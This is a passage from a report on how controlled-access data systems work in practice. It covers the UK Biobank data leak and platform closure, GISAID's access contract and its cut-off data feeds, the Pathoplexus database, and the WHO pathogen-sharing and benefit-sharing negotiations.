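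Careless users had exposed records too. On 14 March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that researchers had left participants' data in online code repositories. UK Biobank described the exposure as unintentional. Journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code, and a researcher who uploads a whole project folder can include the data by mistake. Other people can then copy the files before UK Biobank finds them. The code-sharing requirement, meant to make science more open, therefore helped to expose data that participants had agreed to share only with approved researchers.

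### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, interrupting analyses that were running. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May, a date the committee later called unrealistic. Alibaba removed the listings, with help from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank banned four Chinese hospitals but not other institutions in China.

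In its June report the Oversight Committee apologised and made nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted. UK Biobank is to create a dedicated security team, audit whether institutions have deleted old downloads, commission research on re-identification, and keep the platform shut until it has a checkpoint, which it calls an airlock, for every outgoing file. At the usual volume, checking each file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to use AI software for most of the work. One expert told the Science Media Centre that ending downloads was the most important change because it removed a weakness "built on trust".

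In July the Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance on access to genomic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance relies on the "Five Safes" framework, which covers the data, the projects, the people, the setting and the outputs. UK Biobank had said that it followed this framework before the breach. Its "safe outputs" step was to review researchers' publications, which could not detect a stolen table because the table would not be published.

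Access has been slow to return. In the notice *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), promised a phased reopening from September and a six-month extension for every project. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not download the results. Staff would begin checking a limited number of files later in the year, and software would take over by early 2027, although the committee's detailed timetable gave April to June. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the reopening date depended on outside security experts, the bodies that supply health records, and each institution's compliance with its obligations.

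Users were still asking for news in mid-September. Caixin's report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) says Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what researchers will be able to export from the platform. Scientists without an approved project have to wait longer, because UK Biobank has stopped accepting new applications and hopes to resume in late 2026. It does not expect to release new data before the first half of 2027, according to its page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

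### What the gate protected and what it cost

Controlled access protected participants' identities better than it protected their records. UK Biobank knows of only one participant whom an outsider has re-identified in 14 years, and that person was cooperating with *The Guardian*. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who matched a record to a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The committee found little hard evidence on the risk of re-identification, and wants the new research to consider what AI models can infer from rare diseases and people's social media posts.

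The committee also believes that nobody bought the records. However, a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained a sample of real participant data from one of the listings. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing from the study, fewer than the 166 who left after earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data.

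After the leak, UK Biobank could use its project records and contracts to trace files to particular projects, demand explanations and cut off the institutions. But its monitoring did not detect the listings, and the committee's independent risk expert said UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email. A bar on all Chinese institutions, like NIH's, would probably have prevented these three leaks. It would also have excluded many researchers who had done nothing wrong, perhaps including the one who reported the sale, and it would not have stopped researchers elsewhere from uploading data with their code.

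Researchers lost at least six months of access because of what a few people had done. Some missed thesis deadlines or conference submissions, and others worried about grants tied to project milestones. UK Biobank waived storage charges during the closure and promised to extend computing credits, but doctoral students cannot always get more time to finish their degrees. The delay to family doctors' records will also hold up work on conditions such as dementia, which hospital records often miss.

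A check on outgoing files would have disrupted research much less than the closure did, because researchers could have kept working while they waited for approval of their results. UK Biobank had spent from March 2025 to February 2026 drawing up the specification for an automated system. If it had started with a slower manual check in 2024, when it moved researchers onto the platform, it might have avoided both the leaks and the shutdown, though it would have needed far more staff or had to accept long queues.

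Closing the platform did not remove the copies already on researchers' own computers. UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects, and in April 2026 about 1,200 unfinished projects still held theirs legitimately. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting the data. Collins has made proof of deletion a condition of regaining access to the platform, which gives institutions with current projects a strong reason to comply. Institutions that no longer need UK Biobank have much less reason to respond, and UK Biobank would have to use its contractual right to audit them.

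## Pathogen sequences shared by contract through GISAID

GISAID, the largest database of virus genomes, also requires users to accept a contract, but no committee reads their research plans first. Anyone can register for free under their own name, agree to the terms and download sequences. Unlike UK Biobank's contract, which protects its volunteers, GISAID's protects the laboratories and countries that supply the sequences.

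### The bargain of 2006

In 2006, while H5N1 bird flu was killing people in Asia, laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) kept many of the virus's sequences in a password-protected database that only about 15 groups could open. Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary virologist, turned down a password that year, put her sequence of a Nigerian sample in GenBank, and urged others to do the same.

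Governments in the affected countries, by contrast, objected that once a sequence was in GenBank, a foreign laboratory could publish on it, or a company could design a vaccine from it, without telling the country where the patient had died. Indonesia refused to send virus samples to WHO for similar reasons.

In August 2006, more than 70 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates, backed the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID) in a letter to *Nature*, according to EncycloReader. They proposed a compromise in which members would share sequences with one another, analyse them jointly, and deposit them in the INSDC databases within six months. Indonesia agreed to share its sequences through GISAID, which its health minister considered "fair and transparent".

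By the time the database opened in May 2008, its organisers had dropped the six-month deadline. Sequences stayed under GISAID's terms indefinitely and reached INSDC only if the laboratory chose to deposit them there too. This made GISAID less open from the start than the 2006 letter had proposed. Most disputes since then have been about how GISAID applies the 2008 terms.

### What users agree to

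A GISAID user accepts four main obligations under the Database Access Agreement:

- Keep the login private. GISAID gives access to individuals, never to institutions or groups.
- Pass data only to other registered users, and do not feed it into another database or website.
- Acknowledge both the laboratory that took the sample and the one that sequenced it.
- Make "best efforts" to collaborate with the laboratories that supplied the samples when analysing their data.

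The laboratories keep whatever rights they have in their sequences. GISAID acts as custodian of the sequences and can suspend anyone it suspects of breaking the agreement.

| | GISAID | INSDC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can download | Registered individuals | Anyone, without giving a name |
| Passing data on | Only to registered users | No limits |
| Credit to producers | A contractual duty | A scientific custom |
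| Publishing on others' data | Users must try to collaborate, with no end date | No conditions |
| Copying the whole collection | By separate agreement with GISAID | Open to anyone |
| Penalty for misuse | Loss of access | None |

GISAID's terms also limit what scientists can publish with their papers. McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (2025), used GISAID sequences to estimate how well border controls kept new coronavirus variants out of Canada. They could not publish the sequences alongside the paper. Instead, they gave an identifier that leads to a public list of every contributing laboratory, and offered their processed files to registered GISAID users on request. Readers therefore need a GISAID account to check the result.

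### What the contract achieved

China used GISAID in 2013 to release the first genomes of H7N9, a new bird flu, soon after it reported the first human cases. GISAID opened its coronavirus collection in January 2020. The collection held more than 450,000 genomes by late January 2021 and about 700,000 from over 160 countries by March 2021. According to GISAID's *222 Countries SARS CoV 2 data sharing* (2026), the total reached 17.6 million at the end of January 2026.

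In mid-November 2026, GISAID's home page listed 22,655,610 submissions across its databases for influenza, coronavirus, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), mpox and mosquito-borne viruses (GISAID, 2026). The page does not break down the total, but subtracting January's coronavirus figure leaves at most about 5 million for the other viruses, including influenza. In November, GISAID also published genomes from three new human cases of H5N1 in Washington State.

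GISAID calculates that the average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. This average exaggerates the share of the world's data that is missing from open databases, because it gives the Bahamas, with 422 sequences, the same weight as the United States. *Addressing pandemic wide systematic errors in the SARS-CoV-2 phylogeny* (2026) describes a family tree of 4,471,579 viruses rebuilt entirely from public data as of June 2024. But the 90% figure is fair for many smaller countries, because outsiders would see few of their viruses without GISAID.

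The contract probably deserves some of the credit. Indonesia agreed to it while refusing to share samples under WHO's system, which suggests the terms mattered. Later, laboratories also had reason to choose GISAID because so many others already used it. Volunteers who track new variants work mainly with its data and correct errors by hand. According to *PETRA* (2025), a paper on predicting coronavirus mutations, the fully public version of one widely used family tree may contain more errors because it lacks these corrections.

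### The first SARS-CoV-2 genome

The first public genome of the new coronavirus was released outside GISAID and INSDC. On 3 January 2020, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, received a sample from a patient in Wuhan. The same day, China's health ministry told laboratories not to publish anything about the new disease without permission. Zhang's team finished the genome on 5 January, warned the authorities and sent the sequence to GenBank, which still had not released it a week later.

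Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who worked with Zhang, phoned him on 11 January to ask for permission to publish the sequence. Zhang, who was on a plane waiting to take off, agreed. Within an hour Holmes and Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh had posted it on virological.org, a discussion site for virologists. Holmes invited everyone to download, share and analyse the sequence, and asked only that people get in touch before publishing on it in a journal, much as the Fort Lauderdale meeting had recommended. Knowledge latency was about six days. By 13 January NIH and Moderna had chosen the sequence for their vaccine.

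On 12 January the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" and gave no public reason. In 2024 Zhang slept outside the building for several nights after the health centre that housed the laboratory told the team to leave. The centre said it was renovating for safety reasons, and nobody has shown that the eviction was a punishment for the 2020 release. No open-data commitment could have protected Zhang, because a funder can punish grantees for withholding data but can do little for scientists whose government forbids them to release it.

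GISAID says instead that the first genomes became available on its platform on 10 January, from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). Chinese laboratories did submit genomes to GISAID around that date, but the submission dates don't show when other users could first open them. Only GISAID has the logs that could settle this, whereas the virological.org post is public. WHO's first situation report gives 12 January as the day China shared the sequence. In 2026 Trevor Bedford and Richard Neher, who run the virus-tracking website Nextstrain and were by then in their own dispute with GISAID, cited GISAID's account as an earlier case of the organization rewriting history.

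### The Wuhan market sequences

From January 2020, China CDC staff swabbed stalls, drains and cages at the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. They described the results in a 2022 preprint but did not publish the raw sequences. In early March 2023, Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist at the French research agency CNRS, found some of the sequences in GISAID.

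Débarre and scientists in several other countries found genetic material from raccoon dogs and other wild mammals in swabs that had also tested positive for the virus. This showed that animals that can catch the virus had been at the stalls where it was found, but not that they were infected, since a sick person could have contaminated the same surface. After the group contacted the Chinese scientists, the sequences disappeared from GISAID. The group informed WHO on 12 March and posted its report on Zenodo, a general research repository, on 20 March.

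In an email the next day, GISAID (2023) told the group that it had suspended their access while it investigated complaints. GISAID gave its reasons to *The Hindu*, whose article is reprinted in Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2023). It said that China CDC had complained, that the group knew the Chinese team had a paper under review, and that most of the group had ignored GISAID's questions for eight days. GISAID restored access soon after they replied, but said that its review was unfinished.

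The authors acknowledged receiving GISAID's emails but said that some of the emails falsely accused people of breaking the terms. They had published an analysis, not the sequences, so the dispute was about whether they had tried hard enough to collaborate. The access agreement does not say how to judge that, or when the producers' claim to publish first runs out. China CDC had held these data for three years. Under NIH's 2007 embargo, by contrast, other scientists could have published 12 months after the data became available.

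Several of the scientists studied coronavirus evolution every day, and the suspension also briefly cut off their access to millions of sequences from other countries whose laboratories had not complained. China CDC published its own paper in *Nature* two weeks later. GISAID said that the Chinese scientists alone had decided to withhold the raw data.

### Who decides on access

Complaints about GISAID's discretion were common before the market dispute. In December 2020 Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied for an automated feed of GISAID's full data for a website that shows what is known about each position in the virus's genome. GISAID did not grant the feed and took away two convenient bulk files that Hinrichs already used, according to Wadman (2021), *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. Hinrichs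 then had to download the sequences 10,000 at a time. By 2023 this had taken 750 hours, according to a press report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *A Fragile Institutional Foundation Means Genomic Surveillance Is a Disaster*.

A dozen scientists told Wadman about similar trouble, including unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. Many would not give their names because they feared losing access. One described being "terrified" of taking a wrong step. These interviews can't show how often GISAID treated people unfairly, and thousands of users had no complaint. But the fear itself does harm, because scientists who depend on a database are less likely to criticise it in public. In April 2023 Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen reported in *Science* on how little outsiders knew about who ran GISAID and how it spent its money.

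Two non-profit organisations, one in Germany and one in the United States, administer GISAID. According to GISAID's *Governance & Expertise*, a committee of three prominent scientists appoints the members of the scientific council. In 2022 GISAID added a Compliance Board, which consists of a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency, a retired corporate lawyer and a former Indonesian health official. The laboratories that submit sequences and the scientists who use them do not elect anyone to these bodies.

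### Four feeds, two accounts

GISAID's discretion matters most for data feeds. An ordinary account is enough to study a few thousand genomes, but a website that tracks variants worldwide needs a feed of the whole collection, updated every day or week. GISAID supplies these feeds at its own expense, usually under a second contract called a Data Connectivity Agreement. It stopped four of them between early 2025 and October 2025.

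| Recipient | Feed began | Feed stopped | GISAID's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist linked to COG-UK, Britain's coronavirus sequencing consortium | March 2020 | About January 2025 | Shared login |
| Outbreak.info, a variant-tracking site | October 2021 | January or February 2025 | Site not updated daily |
| Nextstrain | January 2020 | 1 October 2025 | Few downloads of a data package |
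| CoV-Spectrum, a variant-tracking site | May 2021 | About mid-October 2025 | Users could reconstruct sequences |

On 20 January 2026, GISAID defended all four decisions in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026) and published letters to the recipients with their names removed. It stressed that all the recipients kept their ordinary accounts. Members of the four projects replied together the following month (Bedford and Neher, 2026, *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*). Both sides rely largely on emails and contracts, and the evidence differs a lot from case to case.

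GISAID's case against the biologist is the most serious. In its *Individual One redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID says it planted distinctive records in the biologist's feed after hearing that data had reached people without accounts. It says the records turned up where they should not have been, and that its logs showed logins from many places. Staff at a university laboratory also referred to the biologist's username and password as "our credentials". If this is accurate, it is a plain breach of a rule that every user accepts. But GISAID has published neither the logs nor the planted records. It sent its formal letter of termination on 3 January 2026, about a year after cutting off the feed and 17 days before publishing its statement.

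Outbreak.info, by contrast, did not endanger any laboratory's rights. GISAID (2025) found that the site had gone 37 days without an update in December and January while still downloading the data, and had earlier gone 46 days without downloading any. Its developer had promised daily updates. The developer appealed in April 2025, blaming software and staff changes, and GISAID replied that nobody had warned it of problems. The breach therefore seems real, but the penalty made the site's data more out of date than the breach had, because it permanently cut off new data from GISAID.

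The appeal also raises a question about the Compliance Board's independence. In its May 2025 letter, the board described the decision about the developer as its own and said it had reviewed the appeal. If it was referring to the original termination, the board reviewed an appeal against its own decision.

The argument with CoV-Spectrum is partly technical. Its developers had promised to show only totals, such as the share of German samples that carried a certain mutation. But the site's underlying database could also list the mutations in a narrow selection of samples, such as those from one Austrian state on one day from patients aged 50, which might contain only one virus. Mutations are recorded as differences from a standard reference genome, such as "G instead of A at position 23,403", so anyone with the reference and a complete list of one virus's mutations can write out its full sequence.

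*Individual Three redacted correspondence* (GISAID, 2026) gives worked examples from several countries and says that people could anonymously reconstruct more than 17 million genomes from CoV-Spectrum. CoV-Spectrum said in a statement of 12 November 2025 that nobody had ever been able to download the sequences in bulk. Both claims could be true, since the site might have had no bulk download while a user with a script could still rebuild the records one by one. The contract banned data that allowed reconstruction, so GISAID has the stronger argument on this point. In 2023 it had also refused the developers' request to offer an automated interface. But it sent its notice of termination on 14 December, two months after the site's updates had stopped.

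GISAID's reasons for ending Nextstrain's feed are the weakest of the four. Nextstrain draws family trees of viruses so that health agencies can see which variants are spreading. GISAID wrote on 1 October that its resources were limited and that only 79 people had downloaded a Nextstrain data package from its site in seven months, 88 times in total. Bedford and Neher (2025) replied in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that the package was a by-product, created so that others could check their work without breaking GISAID's rule against resharing. In the fact-check exchange they published with the post, they reported more than 36,000 visitors to the trees over the same seven months.

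The emails support Nextstrain's account of the feed's purpose, because GISAID provided the file on 30 January 2020 and the package did not exist until that May. GISAID's own letters are inconsistent on this point. In an email of 16 October, reproduced in its *Individual Four redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID first said that it had authorised the feed only for the package, then that it had also permitted Nextstrain's global tree.

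The same emails support GISAID on other points. In March 2020, Nextstrain had posted dates and locations from GISAID on a public site. Bedford blamed a misunderstanding and corrected the problem when GISAID objected. Nextstrain had also grown from one tree to 56 and added a forecasting page, for which GISAID says it never gave permission. Bedford had left questions from GISAID's lawyer unanswered since January 2023.

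GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the finished trees. Bedford accepted on 27 October, according to GISAID's emails, and GISAID says it never received the technical details it needed. But on 6 November Bedford and Neher wrote that the proposal was not viable, because they change their software constantly and want to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's. They asked for the same file that GISAID already produced for other websites. GISAID answered that an ordinary account does not entitle anyone to a feed. Bedford and Neher say the two sides have not corresponded since.

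Nextstrain had planned to mention a rumour that GISAID was asking other groups for about $100,000 a year, but removed it after GISAID denied ever asking for money.

Updates to Nextstrain's tree based on GISAID data stopped on 1 October 2025. Nextstrain now updates only the trees it builds from INSDC data, which miss much of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) warns that a similar interruption early in the next pandemic would be devastating. It also faults INSDC for anonymous downloads, weak governance and dependence on governments that could cut its funding.

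GISAID has kept its central promise, since registered users can still download sequences for free. It never promised anyone a feed, but health agencies relied on feeds that GISAID could end at any time for a serious or minor breach, with no published standard for telling the two apart. Bedford and Neher asked how a website could apply for a feed, and GISAID did not answer.

### Pathoplexus

In August 2024 a group of scientists opened Pathoplexus, a virus database that tries to give laboratories some of GISAID's protection while giving its own managers less discretion. Nextstrain discloses that some of its staff are involved in Pathoplexus, so some of the criticism of GISAID comes from people with a stake in an alternative. However, Pathoplexus opened more than a year before GISAID ended Nextstrain's feed.

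In its launch announcement, Pathoplexus (2024) describes two ways to submit a sequence. Under open terms, it forwards the sequence to INSDC at once. Under restricted terms, anyone can download the sequence immediately, but others cannot publish a paper focused on it without involving the laboratory that submitted it. They can use it as background, for instance as one of thousands of viruses in a family tree. The restriction lasts at most a year, after which the sequence goes to INSDC.

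Pathoplexus's restricted terms resemble NIH's abandoned embargo, whose dates users found hard to track. Pathoplexus attaches the terms to each record and requires websites that show the data to display the terms too, which should reduce that problem.

Transfer to INSDC also limits the power of Pathoplexus's managers, because everyone could still get the older sequences elsewhere if they closed the database or began to exclude people. The software, called Loculus, is free, so a dissatisfied group could set up a copy under different managers. Members elect the five-person board, which publishes its minutes. At launch, the members came from ten countries. Pathoplexus plans to add regional copies that exchange sequences, so that contributing countries can host their own data.

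These rules would not have settled every dispute at GISAID. If the Wuhan market data had been under Pathoplexus's restricted terms in March 2023, Débarre's group could not have published its report then either, because the market sequences were the report's main subject. But the group would have known when it could publish, at most a year after the upload, and would not have had to argue about what counts as a best effort to collaborate.

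Pathoplexus also gives up the control over access that first persuaded governments to trust GISAID. GISAID identifies its users and can cut them off, but Pathoplexus lets anyone download everything, so it must rely on journals and other scientists to enforce its terms. A health ministry that wants to know which company has downloaded its virus sequences still has a reason to prefer GISAID. Pathoplexus does nothing yet to share the profits from vaccines, but it has promised to follow whatever governments agree under WHO's pandemic treaty. Negotiators have not yet settled which databases the treaty's benefit-sharing system will use.

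New outbreaks have been the best test of Pathoplexus so far. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, according to CDC (2026). Pathoplexus (2026) added the virus the same day, and by 19 May teams in both countries had used the database to share their first sequences. A week earlier, teams in four countries had submitted sequences of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can spread between people, within two days of the database adding that virus. These teams might have released their data as fast somewhere else, but they chose a database that limits how long its restrictions last.

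Pathoplexus is still small. The counts on its home page totaled about 135,000 genomes in December 2025, many of them copied from INSDC. A 2026 conference report, *The 35th Annual Meeting of the Society of Virology (GfV) in Heidelberg*, puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, still a small percentage of GISAID's total. Direct submissions are a better measure of whether laboratories trust it, and Expasy's *New pathogens and sequences in Pathoplexus* (2026) reported just over 1,500 new ones in March, including the first full measles genomes from Senegal and the first mpox sequences from Angola. By May 2026, Pathoplexus had not announced support for influenza or SARS-CoV-2, so laboratories that wanted protection for those sequences still had to accept GISAID's terms.

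## Virus samples and sequences shared in exchange for vaccines

GISAID's contract entitled Indonesia to credit for its virus sequences, but this did not get the country any vaccines. Indonesia sought vaccines in a separate dispute over virus samples, which national laboratories had been sending to WHO for half a century without asking for anything in return.

### The free exchange of influenza viruses

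Influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers have to update the vaccine almost every year. A network of laboratories coordinated by WHO has tracked these changes since 1952. National laboratories collect swabs from patients, grow the viruses and send a selection to a few WHO centres in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. The centres compare viruses from all over the world, and WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next vaccine. Laboratories in the network then prepare seed viruses that grow well in hens' eggs, and manufacturers use them to make the vaccine.

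Before 2007, no contract specified what a manufacturer owed the country where a virus came from. Countries that sent viruses got early warning and test materials. Those that could afford influenza vaccine also got better vaccine, but poor countries bought very little of it.

This imbalance mattered because of H5N1 bird flu, which killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By early 2007 it had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. If the virus began to spread easily between people, factories worldwide could make only a few hundred million doses of a new vaccine in the first year, and several wealthy governments had already signed contracts for the earliest doses.

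### Indonesia's refusal

In late 2006 Indonesian officials learned that CSL, an Australian company, had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain of H5N1 without the government's agreement. The government expected to pay a commercial price for the vaccine, if it could get any. Around the end of the year the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to WHO's centres. Indonesia pointed out that under WHO's own 2005 guidance, the centres were supposed to get a country's consent before passing its viruses to anyone outside the network.

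Supari's position became known as "viral sovereignty", the idea that a state owns the viruses found on its territory. The idea had some basis in law, because the Convention on Biological Diversity recognises states' authority over their genetic resources. Critics replied that the treaty was meant for plants and animals worth conserving, and that Indonesians would be the first to suffer if the virus changed and nobody noticed. Without samples, the centres could not easily tell whether H5N1 was becoming resistant to drugs or better at infecting people.

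Indonesia sent only a few more samples over the next two years, despite a visit by WHO officials and an interim agreement in early 2007. That May, WHO's member states agreed to negotiate new terms for sharing viruses. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic began during the negotiations, and poor countries without vaccine contracts had to depend on donations. WHO distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, beginning in January 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the world.

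### The 2011 framework, step by step

Member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* calls it the only functioning multilateral system that trades access to pathogens for public health benefits. The Framework is a resolution, so it does not legally bind governments, and its force comes from two standard contracts.

When a national laboratory finds an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic, it sends a sample to the WHO network under the first contract, which covers transfers between the network's laboratories. By sending it, the country consents to the network passing the virus on to outsiders who accept the Framework's terms. The laboratories agree not to seek patents on the material. The Framework does not cover seasonal influenza viruses, which are still shared under the older arrangement.

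A company that wants the virus has to negotiate and sign the second contract with WHO. It may patent what it develops, but a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as the doses are produced, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, though WHO can accept anything from 5% to 20%. The other options include similar promises for antiviral drugs, and licences that let manufacturers in developing countries make the product.

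If a company made 10 million doses a week and had agreed to donate 10% and reserve another 10% for WHO to buy, WHO would receive a million free doses each week and could buy a million more, starting with the first batch. In 2009, wealthy buyers mostly filled their own orders before donating doses.

Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. Together they owe about $28 million, half of the network's estimated annual running costs. WHO spends the money on preparing for and responding to pandemics, on the network itself and on the Framework's staff.

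WHO says the contracts have secured more than 940 million doses for the next influenza pandemic. If each person needed two doses, as with most H5N1 vaccines so far, that would protect about 470 million people. This is a large improvement on 2009 but still only 6% of the world's population. Strobeyko cites a study of 14 of the contracts, which found that companies preferred to give or reserve products rather than share licences or technology. Poor countries would therefore receive vaccines but gain little ability to make them.

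Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. The legal scholar Michelle Rourke found that the contracts contain *force majeure* clauses, which excuse a company if events beyond its control prevent it from performing. She also found confidentiality clauses that make it hard for outsiders to check what a company promised. A government could also stop doses from leaving the country, as India did with coronavirus vaccine in 2021, and the Framework's contracts do not bind governments.

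### A sequence can replace a sample

The second contract applies to companies that receive physical viruses. In 2011 most vaccine makers needed them, but by 2013 it was possible to start work from the sequence alone. After China released the first H7N9 genomes through GISAID that year, scientists at the drug company Novartis and the J. Craig Venter Institute built the virus's two main surface genes from the published sequences and made a seed virus without waiting for a Chinese sample. Makers of messenger RNA vaccines, such as Moderna, don't need a seed virus.

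A company that takes an influenza sequence from a database owes no doses under the Framework. WHO can ask the company for the yearly contribution because it used the sequence, but only if the company reports that use. Samples are still useful for checking diagnostic tests and for measuring whether a vaccine produces antibodies that stop the live virus, though a company may be able to get them from any country the virus has reached.

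The Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol had the same gap, since they cover physical material. In November 2024 the convention's members invited large companies that profit from sequence data to pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue into a new Cali Fund. Companies don't have to trace each sequence to a country, which avoids most of the paperwork. But payment is voluntary unless a country's law requires it, and the fund is meant mainly for conserving biodiversity, so it would not supply vaccines.

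### National laws and their delays

For viruses outside the Framework, such as Ebola, Zika and the coronaviruses, a country can apply its own law. The Nagoya Protocol, which had 142 parties in 2025, lets each country decide how foreigners obtain consent and agree terms. Under the protocol, governments should consider the need for fast access in health emergencies, but pathogens are not exempt.

Strobeyko examined the laws of 14 countries that claim control over genetic information. Namibia requires a permit for gene sequences and can impose up to ten years in prison for a violation. India requires foreigners to get approval in advance. Malaysia checks people's documents when they apply for a patent, a product licence or public funding. Brazil asks companies to pay 1% of net revenue from products based on its genetic resources, so it collects nothing until a product earns revenue. Uruguay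 has a simpler permit for health emergencies, but few other countries do.

Estimates of how many laws affect pathogen sequences vary. Covington & Burling, a law firm working for the drug industry, counted 39 that apply or probably apply. An academic review by Ljungqvist and colleagues found 22 countries with a written position on the question. The higher figure includes vague laws, but a cautious laboratory may treat those as bans.

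Users in the European Union report that a single negotiation under these laws has taken up to three years and 500 hours of staff time and cost between €500 and €10,000. These figures cover biological research in general, not outbreaks specifically. The clearest outbreak case is Brazil during the Zika epidemic. In February 2016 the Associated Press reported that Brazil was sharing few samples because its 2015 biodiversity law made it legally risky for researchers to send genetic material abroad. American and European laboratories had to work with older strains from elsewhere. Brazil had not yet joined the Nagoya Protocol, so the delay came from its national law alone.

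WHO has also reported that access laws delayed the sharing of some seasonal influenza viruses, which laboratories must exchange in time for the twice-yearly choice of vaccine strains. Such reports probably leave out researchers who decide that asking for access is not worth the trouble.

### A treaty without its annex

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but no country can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

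Under Article 12 of the agreement, countries are to share pathogens and sequences quickly, and users are to share the resulting benefits "on an equal footing". Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to it as they produce them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell WHO the rest at affordable prices. Unlike the influenza framework, the agreement covers sequences as well as samples. It leaves who must participate and what makes them sign to be settled in the annex.

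The annex was due in May 2026. On 22 May, with no text agreed, the Assembly extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), published in the Geneva Telegram of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the Assembly also gave the negotiators the job of preparing the contracts. That makes it harder to settle for voluntary promises. More than 80 developing countries had proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries argued that imposing full obligations on everyone from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small firms and drive users away from the system.

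Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes where the text stood after the September round for Third World Network, a group that supports the developing countries' position. Negotiators were close to agreeing that a country that detects a dangerous pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated laboratories and databases, and attach a permanent identifier to both. But they had not agreed to make this a legal duty. Many developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others objected that a virus found in remote wildlife might pose no immediate threat, and one delegate said that countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak.

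Nine rounds of negotiations had produced no agreement by mid-November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. The target remains May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

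### The federated and hybrid models

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each presented a design for the system. Buder notes that the designs share many features, including a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised databases that meet minimum standards, permanent identifiers and binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ on who holds the data and when a company must commit to sharing vaccines.

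| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are stored | With countries or regional bodies | In existing databases that WHO recognises |
| Who can use them | Registered users | Anyone, or registered users only, depending on the database |
| What users take away | Results of an analysis | The sequences, under terms of use |
| When manufacturers commit | Before access | Before access, by a promise to sign later, or not as a condition of access |
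| Sharing outside the system | The Africa Group objects to parallel channels | Allowed |

In the federated model, a user registers once with a central catalogue, which forwards each request to the country or region that holds the data. A manufacturer must accept the data holder's terms and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. The Africa Group says this model need not be slow. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, quotes its claim that a European network for genomic data works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

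That comparison is weaker than it looks. A geneticist may only need to know how many samples carry a certain mutation, but a messenger RNA vaccine contains a copy of a viral gene, so its designer needs the sequence itself. Nextstrain also has to compare sequences from many countries. Even exported results could reveal the data, as GISAID complained about CoV-Spectrum. If the Africa Group allows manufacturers to export the sequence, it has to rely on contracts to control the copies, as GISAID does.

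The EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), give the supplying country three options, labelled green, orange and red. Under green, a user accepts basic terms, such as those on biosafety, but owes no benefits as a condition of access. Under orange, the user promises to sign a benefit-sharing contract later. Under red, a manufacturer must sign the contract before it gets access. Under all three, manufacturers that have joined the system would owe benefits in an emergency. Countries could also keep their own arrangements outside the system.

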